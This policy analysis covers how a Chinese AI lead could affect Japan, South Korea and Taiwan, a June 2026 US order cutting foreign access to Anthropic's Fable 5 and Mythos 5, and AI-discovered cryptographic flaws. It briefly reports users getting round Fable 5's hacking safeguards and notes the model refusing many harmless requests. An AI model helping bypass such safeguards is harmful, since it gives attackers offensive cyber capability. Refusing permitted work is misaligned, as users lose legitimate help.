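
### Japan

China already pressures Japan around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports more Chinese "gray zone" activity near the islands, meaning coercion short of war, in its *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs (Year in Review)* (2025).

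Japan is responding at sea partly with an upgraded version of its Type 12 anti-ship missile. If the missile flew at 900 kilometres an hour, a ship 900 kilometres away could move about 55 kilometres before the missile arrived. The Type 12 is therefore designed to receive new target positions by satellite in flight. This lets Japan strike from much farther away, but it also gives China a reason to attack the satellites and ground stations. Some of the PLA's requests are for software to track satellites and work out their orbits.

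More Chinese missile factories would be a bigger problem for Japan's missile defences than better Chinese AI models. If Japan fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, it will need 200 more interceptors for every 100 missiles China adds. Japan and the United States are in a stronger position with submarines, because the PLA is weak at finding them. If AI fixed that weakness, Japan would lose one of its best reasons to think American forces could win.

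Japan has been slow to adopt military AI. Brian Waidelich of the Center for Naval Analyses compared it with South Korea at a February 2026 workshop held by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. According to *AI's Impact on China's Security Strategy and Asian Regional Security* (Seow, 2026), he found that South Korea has more centralised military decision-making, tries out new systems in demonstration units and sets concrete targets, while Japan spreads authority more widely and has fewer numerical goals. Civilian adoption is slow too. Only about a quarter of Japanese companies actively use AI, according to *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI* (Buzna, 2026), although the government approved a $65 billion package for chips, data centres and supercomputers in 2024.

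Japan also has a policy it calls strategic indispensability. The government identifies technologies in which Japanese companies lead, then subsidises and protects them, so that other countries would lose a great deal by cutting Japan off. Japan's strengths include robotics and precision engineering. Matthews recommends this approach to all American allies as a way to stay relevant if China's technological lead grows.

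The policy is more useful against economic pressure than against an attack. If Chinese factories needed Japanese components, China would have a reason to avoid a trade war, and the United States would have another reason to defend Japan. But Japan would have to keep its technical lead while China tried to replace foreign suppliers, and supplying those components would not give Japan a defense against missiles.

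Matthews also wants the allies to develop technology together and as independently of the United States as possible, because he expects their economic interests to diverge from America's. This technological independence would protect Japan if the United States fell behind, but it would not replace American nuclear protection. Japan would therefore have to pursue it without giving Washington a reason to care less about Japan's defence.

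### South Korea

South Korea's most immediate threat is North Korea, whose nuclear missiles could reach it within minutes. Ariga describes how a warning would pass from sensors through automated processing and data links before any person made a decision. Faster processing could turn an ambiguous signal into an urgent alarm before anyone checked it, as it could between India and Pakistan.

This is conjecture, but a Chinese lead could make North Korea more dangerous if Beijing gave it better software or lists of targets, as Indian planners fear China might do for Pakistan. In an August 2026 Gallup Korea poll, reported in *우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성* (김, 2026), 70% of South Koreans thought the South's military was currently stronger and 21% thought the North's was. Still, 39% thought North Korea might start a war.

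South Korean companies lead the world in high-bandwidth memory, the component whose shortage most holds back Chinese AI chips, so Seoul can influence how quickly China catches up. In *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, Harold (2025) proposes that Seoul and Washington restrict China's access to advanced AI components and keep Chinese AI companies out of both markets.

That choice would be costly for a country whose chip exports reached $173.4 billion in 2025. Buzna warns that South Korea is particularly exposed if the American and Chinese technology industries separate. If China learned to make enough of this memory itself, South Korea would have less influence over Beijing and face a strong new competitor.

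South Korea's debate about nuclear weapons predates any AI gap. The Asan Institute's *2026 Asan Annual Poll* (2026) found in April that 80% of South Koreans supported having their own nuclear weapons, up from 76.2% a year earlier. Support for bringing American nuclear weapons back to the country fell from 66.3% to 60.4%. A Gallup poll in August put support for a South Korean bomb at 65%, with 30% against. The two polls may have asked different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that support fell between April and August. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports majority support in both main parties, including 78% of the conservative People Power Party's supporters and 60% of the ruling Democratic Party's.

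Most South Koreans seem to want nuclear weapons alongside the American alliance, not in place of it. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Asan foreign policy poll shows Koreans' common sense*, 97.1% of respondents supported the alliance and a record 82% wanted American troops to stay. But the share who would choose the United States over China fell from 86% to 72% in a year, while the share who would choose China did not rise, so many people apparently trust the United States less without trusting China more.

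Polls like these may overstate how much people want nuclear weapons. *Worth the Squeeze* (Lee and Kang, 2025) addresses the common criticism that support would drop sharply if people considered the costs. South Korean elites are also more cautious than the public. In a survey reported in Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*, only a minority supported nuclear weapons, but 51% of opponents said they would change their minds if the United States withdrew its protection, for example by removing its ground troops. If 35% were in favour, 52% against and 13% unsure, that switch alone would raise support above 60%.

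Other countries would react if Japan or South Korea acquired nuclear weapons. The Korea Daily's *US poll on South Korea* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans oppose South Korea having nuclear weapons, although 58% support it developing nuclear-powered submarines. Dang's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026) cites a CSIS survey which found that support for nuclear weapons could rise quickly in either country if the other acquired them.

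A Chinese lead in AI would probably not be enough to make South Korea build nuclear weapons. An American withdrawal might be, and a Chinese lead could make a withdrawal more likely by making the country harder to defend. South Koreans already have reasons to wonder whether the United States will stay. *韓國民調* (詹, 2026), published on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, reports that the United States and South Korea held their main annual exercise on a much smaller scale in August 2026 after President Trump ordered cuts.

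### Taiwan

Taiwan, unlike Japan and South Korea, has no defence treaty with the United States, so there is more doubt that the Americans would defend it. At a summit in May 2026, Xi Jinping warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes American policy towards the island as "in flux" after the summit.

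When the two leaders met again in Washington in September, an American analyst told reporters that the United States would not abandon Taiwan for soybeans and Boeing jets (Taipei Times, *US recognizes Taiwan’s value*, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of Americans say that Taiwan's security matters to their own (Focus Taiwan, *Two-thirds of Americans say Taiwan's security matters to U.S*, 2026), but that does not necessarily mean they are willing to fight for Taiwan.

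Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft in an air defence identification zone beyond its own airspace. Chinese aircraft entered this zone 20 times in 2019 and 3,764 times in 2025, according to USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026). With more than ten incursions a day, Taiwan can no longer infer much about China's intentions from one more group of aircraft. AI could help Taiwan notice when a day's pattern is unusual, but it could equally help China disguise an attack as another routine exercise.

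Taiwan would have little time to react once missiles were in the air. The strait is about 180 kilometres wide on average, so a cruise missile travelling at 900 kilometres an hour would cross it in 12 minutes. An invasion would give more warning, because China would have to gather ships and troops in view of satellites.

A blockade would need fewer visible preparations than an invasion. It would also avoid some of the PLA's weaknesses, since Chinese ships could operate close to their own ports and would not have to land an army. Taiwan closed its last nuclear power plant in 2025 and now depends more on imported fuel, while its AI data centres are using more electricity. The PLA has asked for software that learns normal shipping patterns from the position signals ships broadcast. That software could help find a tanker trying to evade the blockade. American submarines would be among the greatest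 dangers to a blockading fleet, so the PLA's requests for submarine detection are especially important to Taiwan.

If American forces came, Taiwan would find it harder than Japan or South Korea to fight alongside them. Ariga notes that Taiwan is outside the American alliance system in the region and has no formal multilateral arrangements for handling the risks of new military technology. Procedures for sharing data are much harder to set up once a war has started.

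Taiwan makes more than 60% of the world's semiconductors and more than 90% of the most advanced ones, according to Buzna. Many people believe this protects the island, an idea often called the silicon shield. For the shield to work, Taiwan's chip industry would have to make China reluctant to attack and the United States willing to help.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance mainly for Washington. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 partners in Taiwan. China wanted to control the island long before modern AI. American export controls already deny China many of the best chips made in Taiwan, and Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei from using foreign factories for advanced chips. China would lose less from a war that destroyed Taiwan's factories if it depended on them less.

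The shield therefore now protects Taiwan mostly by giving Americans a reason to fight. That reason may weaken too, because the United States would need Taiwan less if it made more of its own chips. Trump expects the country to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new American factories will make a meaningful difference in time, because of shortages of labour and water.

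Taiwan's chip factories could also make it a target. If China were behind and feared that the American lead was about to become decisive, it could destroy the factories to hold the United States back. A Chinese lead would weaken that motive, but it would also weaken some restraints on war, because China would need Taiwanese chips less and be more confident of winning.

### Would a Chinese lead make war more likely?

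According to the RSIS workshop report, AI can act as a force multiplier, making existing forces more effective, "without necessarily destabilising deterrence". If AI made both Chinese and American forces 50% more effective, the balance between them would not change. If it made China's forces 50% more effective and America's 20%, China's strength relative to America's would rise by a quarter. Whether that would tempt Beijing to attack depends on how close the balance was before.

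Speakers at the workshop also warned that technology doesn't guarantee good performance. Dennis Wilder of Georgetown University said that Chinese military intelligence often goes straight to Xi with little coordination between agencies, which creates bottlenecks. Faster analysis would not help much if Xi still had to read the results himself.

One discussant, Daniel Balazs, raised the argument that Chinese military AI might even make the region more stable by keeping the United States from becoming too dominant. But that is an argument for parity, and a Chinese lead would create its own imbalance. The workshop's conclusion is sensible, but it only rules out the idea that military AI must cause instability. It doesn't show that a large lead would be safe.

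Kim (2025) worries more about what leaders believe. In *Strategic Alignment or Sovereign AI?*, written for the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a network of research institutes, he warns of a new "cult of the offensive". The phrase refers to the belief among European governments before 1914 that attackers would win quickly, which the trench warfare of the First World War disproved.

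Kim does not think AI clearly favours attackers. It helps both hackers and the people who detect them. Drone swarms make attacks cheaper, but defenders know their own terrain and have better data about it. He fears that leaders will act as if AI favours attack anyway. He cites Zachary Selden's study of American and Chinese statements, strategy documents and media from 2014 to 2022, which found that elites in both countries increasingly saw a great-power war as inevitable.

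In a cult of the offensive, leaders both expect a war and believe that striking first brings victory. A government that expected war but thought defenders would win could build fortifications and wait. The evidence that Chinese leaders believe in striking first is mixed. Two speakers at the RSIS workshop said that advances in military AI were making Chinese policy circles more confident, and another saw some signs that the PLA places too much faith in technology.

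But Chinese observers were also unimpressed by Russia's performance in Ukraine and noticed how cheap drones destroyed expensive equipment. An invasion fleet could be vulnerable in the same way. The evidence therefore supports Kim's argument more as a warning about overconfidence than as a description of how Beijing now plans for war.

Even cautious leaders could get into a war by mistake. Ariga expects new technology to leave less time for decisions and to make incidents spread, for example from satellites to missile warning, though she does not think it overturns deterrence in Northeast Asia. She recommends regular contact between mid-level officials and agreed ways to consult during cyber or space incidents.

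### Why Southeast Asian states can hedge

Most Southeast Asian governments face no threat of invasion comparable to Taiwan's or South Korea's, so they have more freedom to deal with both powers. Malaysia hosts data centres that serve Chinese customers while using American chips. Vietnam's defence policy rules out military alliances and foreign bases. Singapore's national AI programme has built versions of SEA-LION, its language model for the region's languages, on both Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The Philippines aligns itself much more closely with the United States, because it has a defence treaty with Washington and a serious dispute with China in the South China Sea.

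Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hedge more narrowly. Kim describes them as joining some American-led technology efforts while investing in their own AI. South Korea has committed to acquiring 10,000 AI chips, Japan is investing in its own computing infrastructure and in a joint venture with OpenAI, and Taiwan supports a domestic model called FoxBrain. These projects make them less dependent on American companies, but none of the three can turn to China for the military help it gets from the United States.

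A Chinese lead could move Southeast Asia closer to Beijing without any government deciding to change sides. Matthews notes that China has prioritized setting up AI hubs in developing countries, usually without serious American competition. A ministry that chose the cheapest good model each time might end up using mostly Chinese systems. Harold suggests that Washington use South Korea's ties with countries such as Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam to offer an alternative.

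### Signs that a state is changing course

Government decisions are better evidence of a change in strategy than polls or speeches. The table lists decisions that would suggest a government is relying more on the United States, relying more on itself, or accommodating China.

| | Closer to the United States | More self-reliant | Accommodating China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Budgets** | More joint purchases and shared weapons production | More money for domestic missiles, drones, satellites and ammunition | Spending stays flat as Chinese forces grow |
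| **Basing** | More American troops or shared sites | Local forces take over American tasks | Limits on American use of bases in a war over Taiwan |
| **Nuclear policy** | American nuclear weapons return to South Korea | Seoul or Tokyo produces more weapons-usable material than its civilian industry needs | A promise to keep American nuclear weapons out |
| **Technology** | Joint limits on Chinese AI companies and on memory sales to China | State-owned computing centres and domestic models | Ministries move to Chinese models |

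Some decisions could fit more than one column. South Koreans are debating whether one of their own generals should replace an American general as wartime commander of their forces. In the Gallup poll, 46% wanted the change during President Lee Jae Myung's term and 41% wanted to postpone it. The change could strengthen the alliance by making South Korea a more capable partner, or it could prepare for an American departure. American troop numbers and joint exercises after the change would help show which.

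Nuclear-powered submarines are an ambiguous sign too. They would help South Korea follow North Korean submarines, but the need to fuel them could give it a reason to enrich uranium, which is also a step towards building a bomb. A clearer sign would be South Korea giving the three months' notice required to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, North Korea and the United States would then have to decide quickly how to respond.

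## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to its strongest models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order made no exception for allies such as Britain, France and Japan. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5.

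### From a restricted preview to a public launch

In early April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Attackers could use it as easily as defenders, so Anthropic kept it from the public and let these organisations fix their own systems first. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months.

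On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. Most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Some probably still had no access when the order came ten days later.

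ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was also still waiting for access. Anthropic had offered it after weeks of talks, but Agence Europe reported that the two sides had not yet agreed on terms.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, refuses most requests related to hacking, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and went only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners.

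### The order and its reversal

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It required a government licence before Anthropic could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

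Ten days earlier, on 2 June, the White House had issued an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Critics said the export controls amounted to licensing anyway.

Technical staff from both sides met on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

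Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

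OpenAI received no export order, but two White House offices asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it gave the model to only about 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The company planned a wider release within weeks and said it did not want this process to become the "long-term default" (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

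OpenAI was not formally required to cooperate, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

### How an export rule reaches a model used online

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

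Exported chips physically leave the country, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed on servers while users sent questions and received answers. The letter dealt with this partly through a rule on "deemed exports", under which a company that shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner on American soil has legally exported it to the country the foreigner comes from. Showing controlled source code to an Indian engineer in California therefore counts as exporting it to India, unless the engineer is a US permanent resident.

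But the government also had to show that using a model counts as receiving controlled technology. That argument is easiest to make for the model's weights, or trained parameters. Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a rule covering only the weights would affect some of its foreign employees and almost nobody else.

Rozenshtein explains that the model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop something already under export control, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify restricting some answers, but it is a weaker reason to ban a French user from asking Fable 5 to plan a holiday.

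The order went further and treated access to the model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this hard to fit into the existing rules. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these controls. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Its supporters would have had less reason to pursue the bill if the law already covered remote access.

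The government's best reply is that someone who asks a model enough questions can copy part of its ability without seeing its weights, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs. On that precedent, access to a model isn't a release just because someone might extract the technology.

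The order also did not match the regulation it cited. That regulation concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the order's legal basis in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them by the same standard. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

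### Why Americans lost access too

A customer's location doesn't establish their nationality, because a French citizen may work in Chicago. Many companies had also built Anthropic's models into their own software, so one American account could pass on requests from employees of a dozen nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that such indirect use could count as a deemed export. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and had no time to build a system for checking passports. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) adds that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose for the company.

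The government may not have wanted to separate foreigners from Americans. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. When the company refused, officials had no obvious legal way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad, and no agency can recall AI software the way a regulator might recall a medicine. Export control was available immediately, but it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans.

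The order was an odd security policy because it required a French engineer protecting a power grid to get a licence but did not restrict an American criminal. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, also found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while keeping the British from using the best American models. Both criticisms are fair, but they concern the legal tool, not whether the danger was real.

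### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had warned that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities underneath. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. Officials also acted because they suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to an unnamed source cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the safeguards.

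Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow and says that other public models could find the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after more tests, names several of these models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from China.

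Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find a broad way around its safeguards eventually, and officials might reasonably want to act before that happens. But this reasoning would apply to every developer with a strong model, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on others. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop new releases.

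Anthropic's dispute with the administration makes the motive for the June order harder to judge. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. Christakis cites New York Times reporting that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading.

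Days before the order, Amodei had argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Before the models returned, Anthropic added a safeguard that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic says Commerce Department testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the case for an emergency withdrawal looks weak, but the government has not published the assessment it acted on.

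### Who lost what

| Users | What they lost | What they kept or regained |
|---|---|---|
| General public, in America and abroad | Fable 5 | Kept Claude Opus 4.8 and other models; regained Fable 5 on 1 July |
| American organisations on the approved list | Mythos 5 | Could regain it from 26 June |
| Some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco | Newer versions of Mythos | Kept Mythos Preview |
| ENISA | The access it was negotiating | Had Mythos 5 by September |

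The early testers probably kept access to Mythos Preview because the letter named only the two newer models. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Dragos and Cisco, both American companies, so their experience doesn't show whether every foreign tester kept access.

Accounts conflict on whether ENISA lost access it already had. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists it, along with NATO, among organisations that lost existing access. But the same article says ENISA had been in talks only days earlier, and the agency had called the access unconfirmed. ENISA seems to have lost a promise of access rather than a tool it was already using.

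By September, about three months after the original offer, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 for defensive purposes only. Anthropic by then had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute had received, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The export controls had ended in June, so they cannot fully explain why neither had the newer version. Negotiations over security and the scope of ENISA's access had also taken months. Anthropic declined to comment.

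Britain, though a close ally, had no more success when it lobbied Washington for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials expected to lift the restrictions for everyone or for nobody. Britain had also lost access to American nuclear information overnight under the McMahon Act of 1946, but that time it waited twelve years to regain it.

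The June shutdown probably did little practical damage to most defenders. Anthropic had said on 2 June that the main bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. An organisation with hundreds of known flaws could spend the weeks of the shutdown repairing them. A hospital or power company that had not yet scanned its systems had more to lose, especially if an attacker already had a comparable model.

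### What leaders said at the G7

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Newsday (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the US government's recognition that advanced AI could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He also argued that cutting off foreign customers would hurt American AI companies, because customers would not buy a product they feared losing at any moment. TechCrunch's *World leaders want American AI* reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, shared the concern about a sudden cut-off. According to Silicon Canals, Modi said that democracies needed access to the best models to protect critical infrastructure.

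Others were less critical. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, but argued that both sides benefited from Europe's use of the best models. Her technology spokesman had said on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wanted the G7 to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, which now comes from China.

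The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, and Macron expected progress within weeks. But *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter) reports only one commitment from the joint statement, which was to have officials study AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) finds that the share of summit commitments on digital matters fell from 47% in 2025. The share fell largely because the leaders made so many commitments on other subjects.

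French politicians at home were much angrier. Jordan Bardella on the far right wanted more support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Such agreement is rare in French politics, though it did not extend to how much to spend on the problem.

### What changed afterwards

The clearest changes were in the United States. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The scale could prevent another argument over whether a narrow weakness justifies a worldwide withdrawal. But American officials will see the strongest models before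 most allied governments, which gives Washington more time to decide who else should have them.

The European Commission and ENISA have been working on a plan for controlled access to advanced models, which includes a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The plan could shorten the next negotiation by settling in advance how a European agency would handle a dangerous model, but Europe would still need American permission if Washington required a licence again.

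Several other European measures were planned before the June order, so it can't have caused them. The Commission had already presented a package to build up European AI, cloud services and chips, and the EU's power to enforce its AI Act against developers of general-purpose models was already due to begin on 2 August. IAPP reports that a Commission spokesman said in the spring that this power would help secure access to Mythos if needed. European law might require Anthropic to let regulators examine a model, but it can't cancel an American export order, so the company could face contradictory demands from the EU and the United States.

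Macron promised more money for French AI, but without a published sum, the promise counts only as a statement. It is hard to find a budget or a large contract that clearly changed because of the order. Governments rarely change either in three weeks, and the matter became much less urgent once Fable 5 returned.

### How much the allies depend on Washington

The order showed that one government could withdraw the strongest public AI model from the whole world in an evening, without consulting its allies. It gave no schedule for the model's return, and neither British lobbying nor European talks with the White House produced an exemption. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls this conditional access, because Washington decides who may use a capability and for what.

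The cutoff was a mild test of how much other states depend on American models. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few ministries or hospitals could have come to rely on it. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. Nobody can estimate from nineteen days without Fable 5 how much damage a government would suffer if it lost every American model for a year.

The case also provides little evidence about deliberate pressure on allies, because the United States did not demand a trade concession or a change in foreign policy in return for access. Christakis argues that Europeans were wrong to call the order a "kill switch" aimed at them, since Americans lost the models too. His argument is convincing for 12 June but less so for 26 June, when American organisations began to get Mythos 5 back and their European counterparts did not.

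The episode may have been short because the order also harmed Americans. Anthropic's American customers complained, members of Congress asked questions, and investors had reason to worry about a company that was preparing to sell shares. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could exclude only foreigners, and there would be less pressure at home to lift it. Greenberg Traurig already suggests that companies identify which of their users are foreign nationals, and the list of 26 June shows how the government can approve organisations one by one.

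Macron's warning about lost customers would then become the main restraint. It has some force, because American companies want to sell abroad and Chinese developers offer alternatives. Reddie notes that nobody can practically contain an open-weight model once its developer has published it. A ministry that runs one on its own computers can keep using it after an order like the one of 12 June, though it may have to accept a weaker model.

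## December 2026: cryptographic weaknesses disclosed first to one government

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to replace some of their cryptography sooner than planned. AI companies had privately warned the US government about weaknesses in cryptographic methods used worldwide. Governments that Washington had not briefed learned of the problem from press releases, which did not name the methods. The United States, which had cut off its allies' access to an AI model in June, now knew more about these weaknesses in other countries' security than most of those countries did.

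### What the companies found and whom they told

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December saying that researchers at each company had found flaws in widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics and have existed as long as the algorithms, so other researchers could find them too. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms or said how or exactly when they found the flaws.

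The NSA and two other American agencies had already said on 2 December that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They called for upgrades "with the interests of the American people front of mind". Any government might put its own people first in this way, but people in other countries rely on the same algorithms.

Britain knew more about the discovery than most states. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. When journalists asked why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA, which suggests that even a briefed ally could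 not decide for itself what to tell its public.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling American officials since the summer that their work on the relevant mathematics was going much faster than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

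Outsiders have had to guess which algorithms are weak. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that someone may have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of public-key cryptography, without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported that RSA-2048, another common method, was not broken.

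Cryptographers call a method broken once an attack is faster than the design should allow, even if nobody could carry it out. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve, for example, should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. A hypothetical attack that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need some 40,000 years to complete it. A discovery can therefore be valid without being an immediate danger, though attacks tend to improve.

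### What public-key cryptography does and how to replace it

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages once had to agree on a key beforehand. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secret messages over an open network. Each person has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key. A sender locks a message with the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key opens it. The keys can also be used for signatures, as when a software company signs an update with its private key and customers' computers check the signature with the company's public key.

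Public-key cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. RSA uses multiplication. It is easy to multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, and finding the two factors of 3,233 is not much harder, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the 617-digit numbers used in RSA-2048. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one-way problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so the US standards agency NIST has approved post-quantum algorithms based on other mathematics.

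Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, private calls, cars and a city's electrical grid among the things that cryptography protects. An attacker who broke public-key cryptography could read intercepted messages. An attacker who could forge digital signatures might get a power company's computers to install a malicious update that looked genuine.

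Moving to the new algorithms is slow because the old ones are built into many products. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the NSA's instructions, under which operators must list every public-key algorithm they use, modernise the systems that issue and check keys, and decide what to do with equipment that nobody can update. Whitehouse estimates that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and ordinary users will get it through automatic updates. A country with old control systems and few specialists will find the rest of the move much harder.

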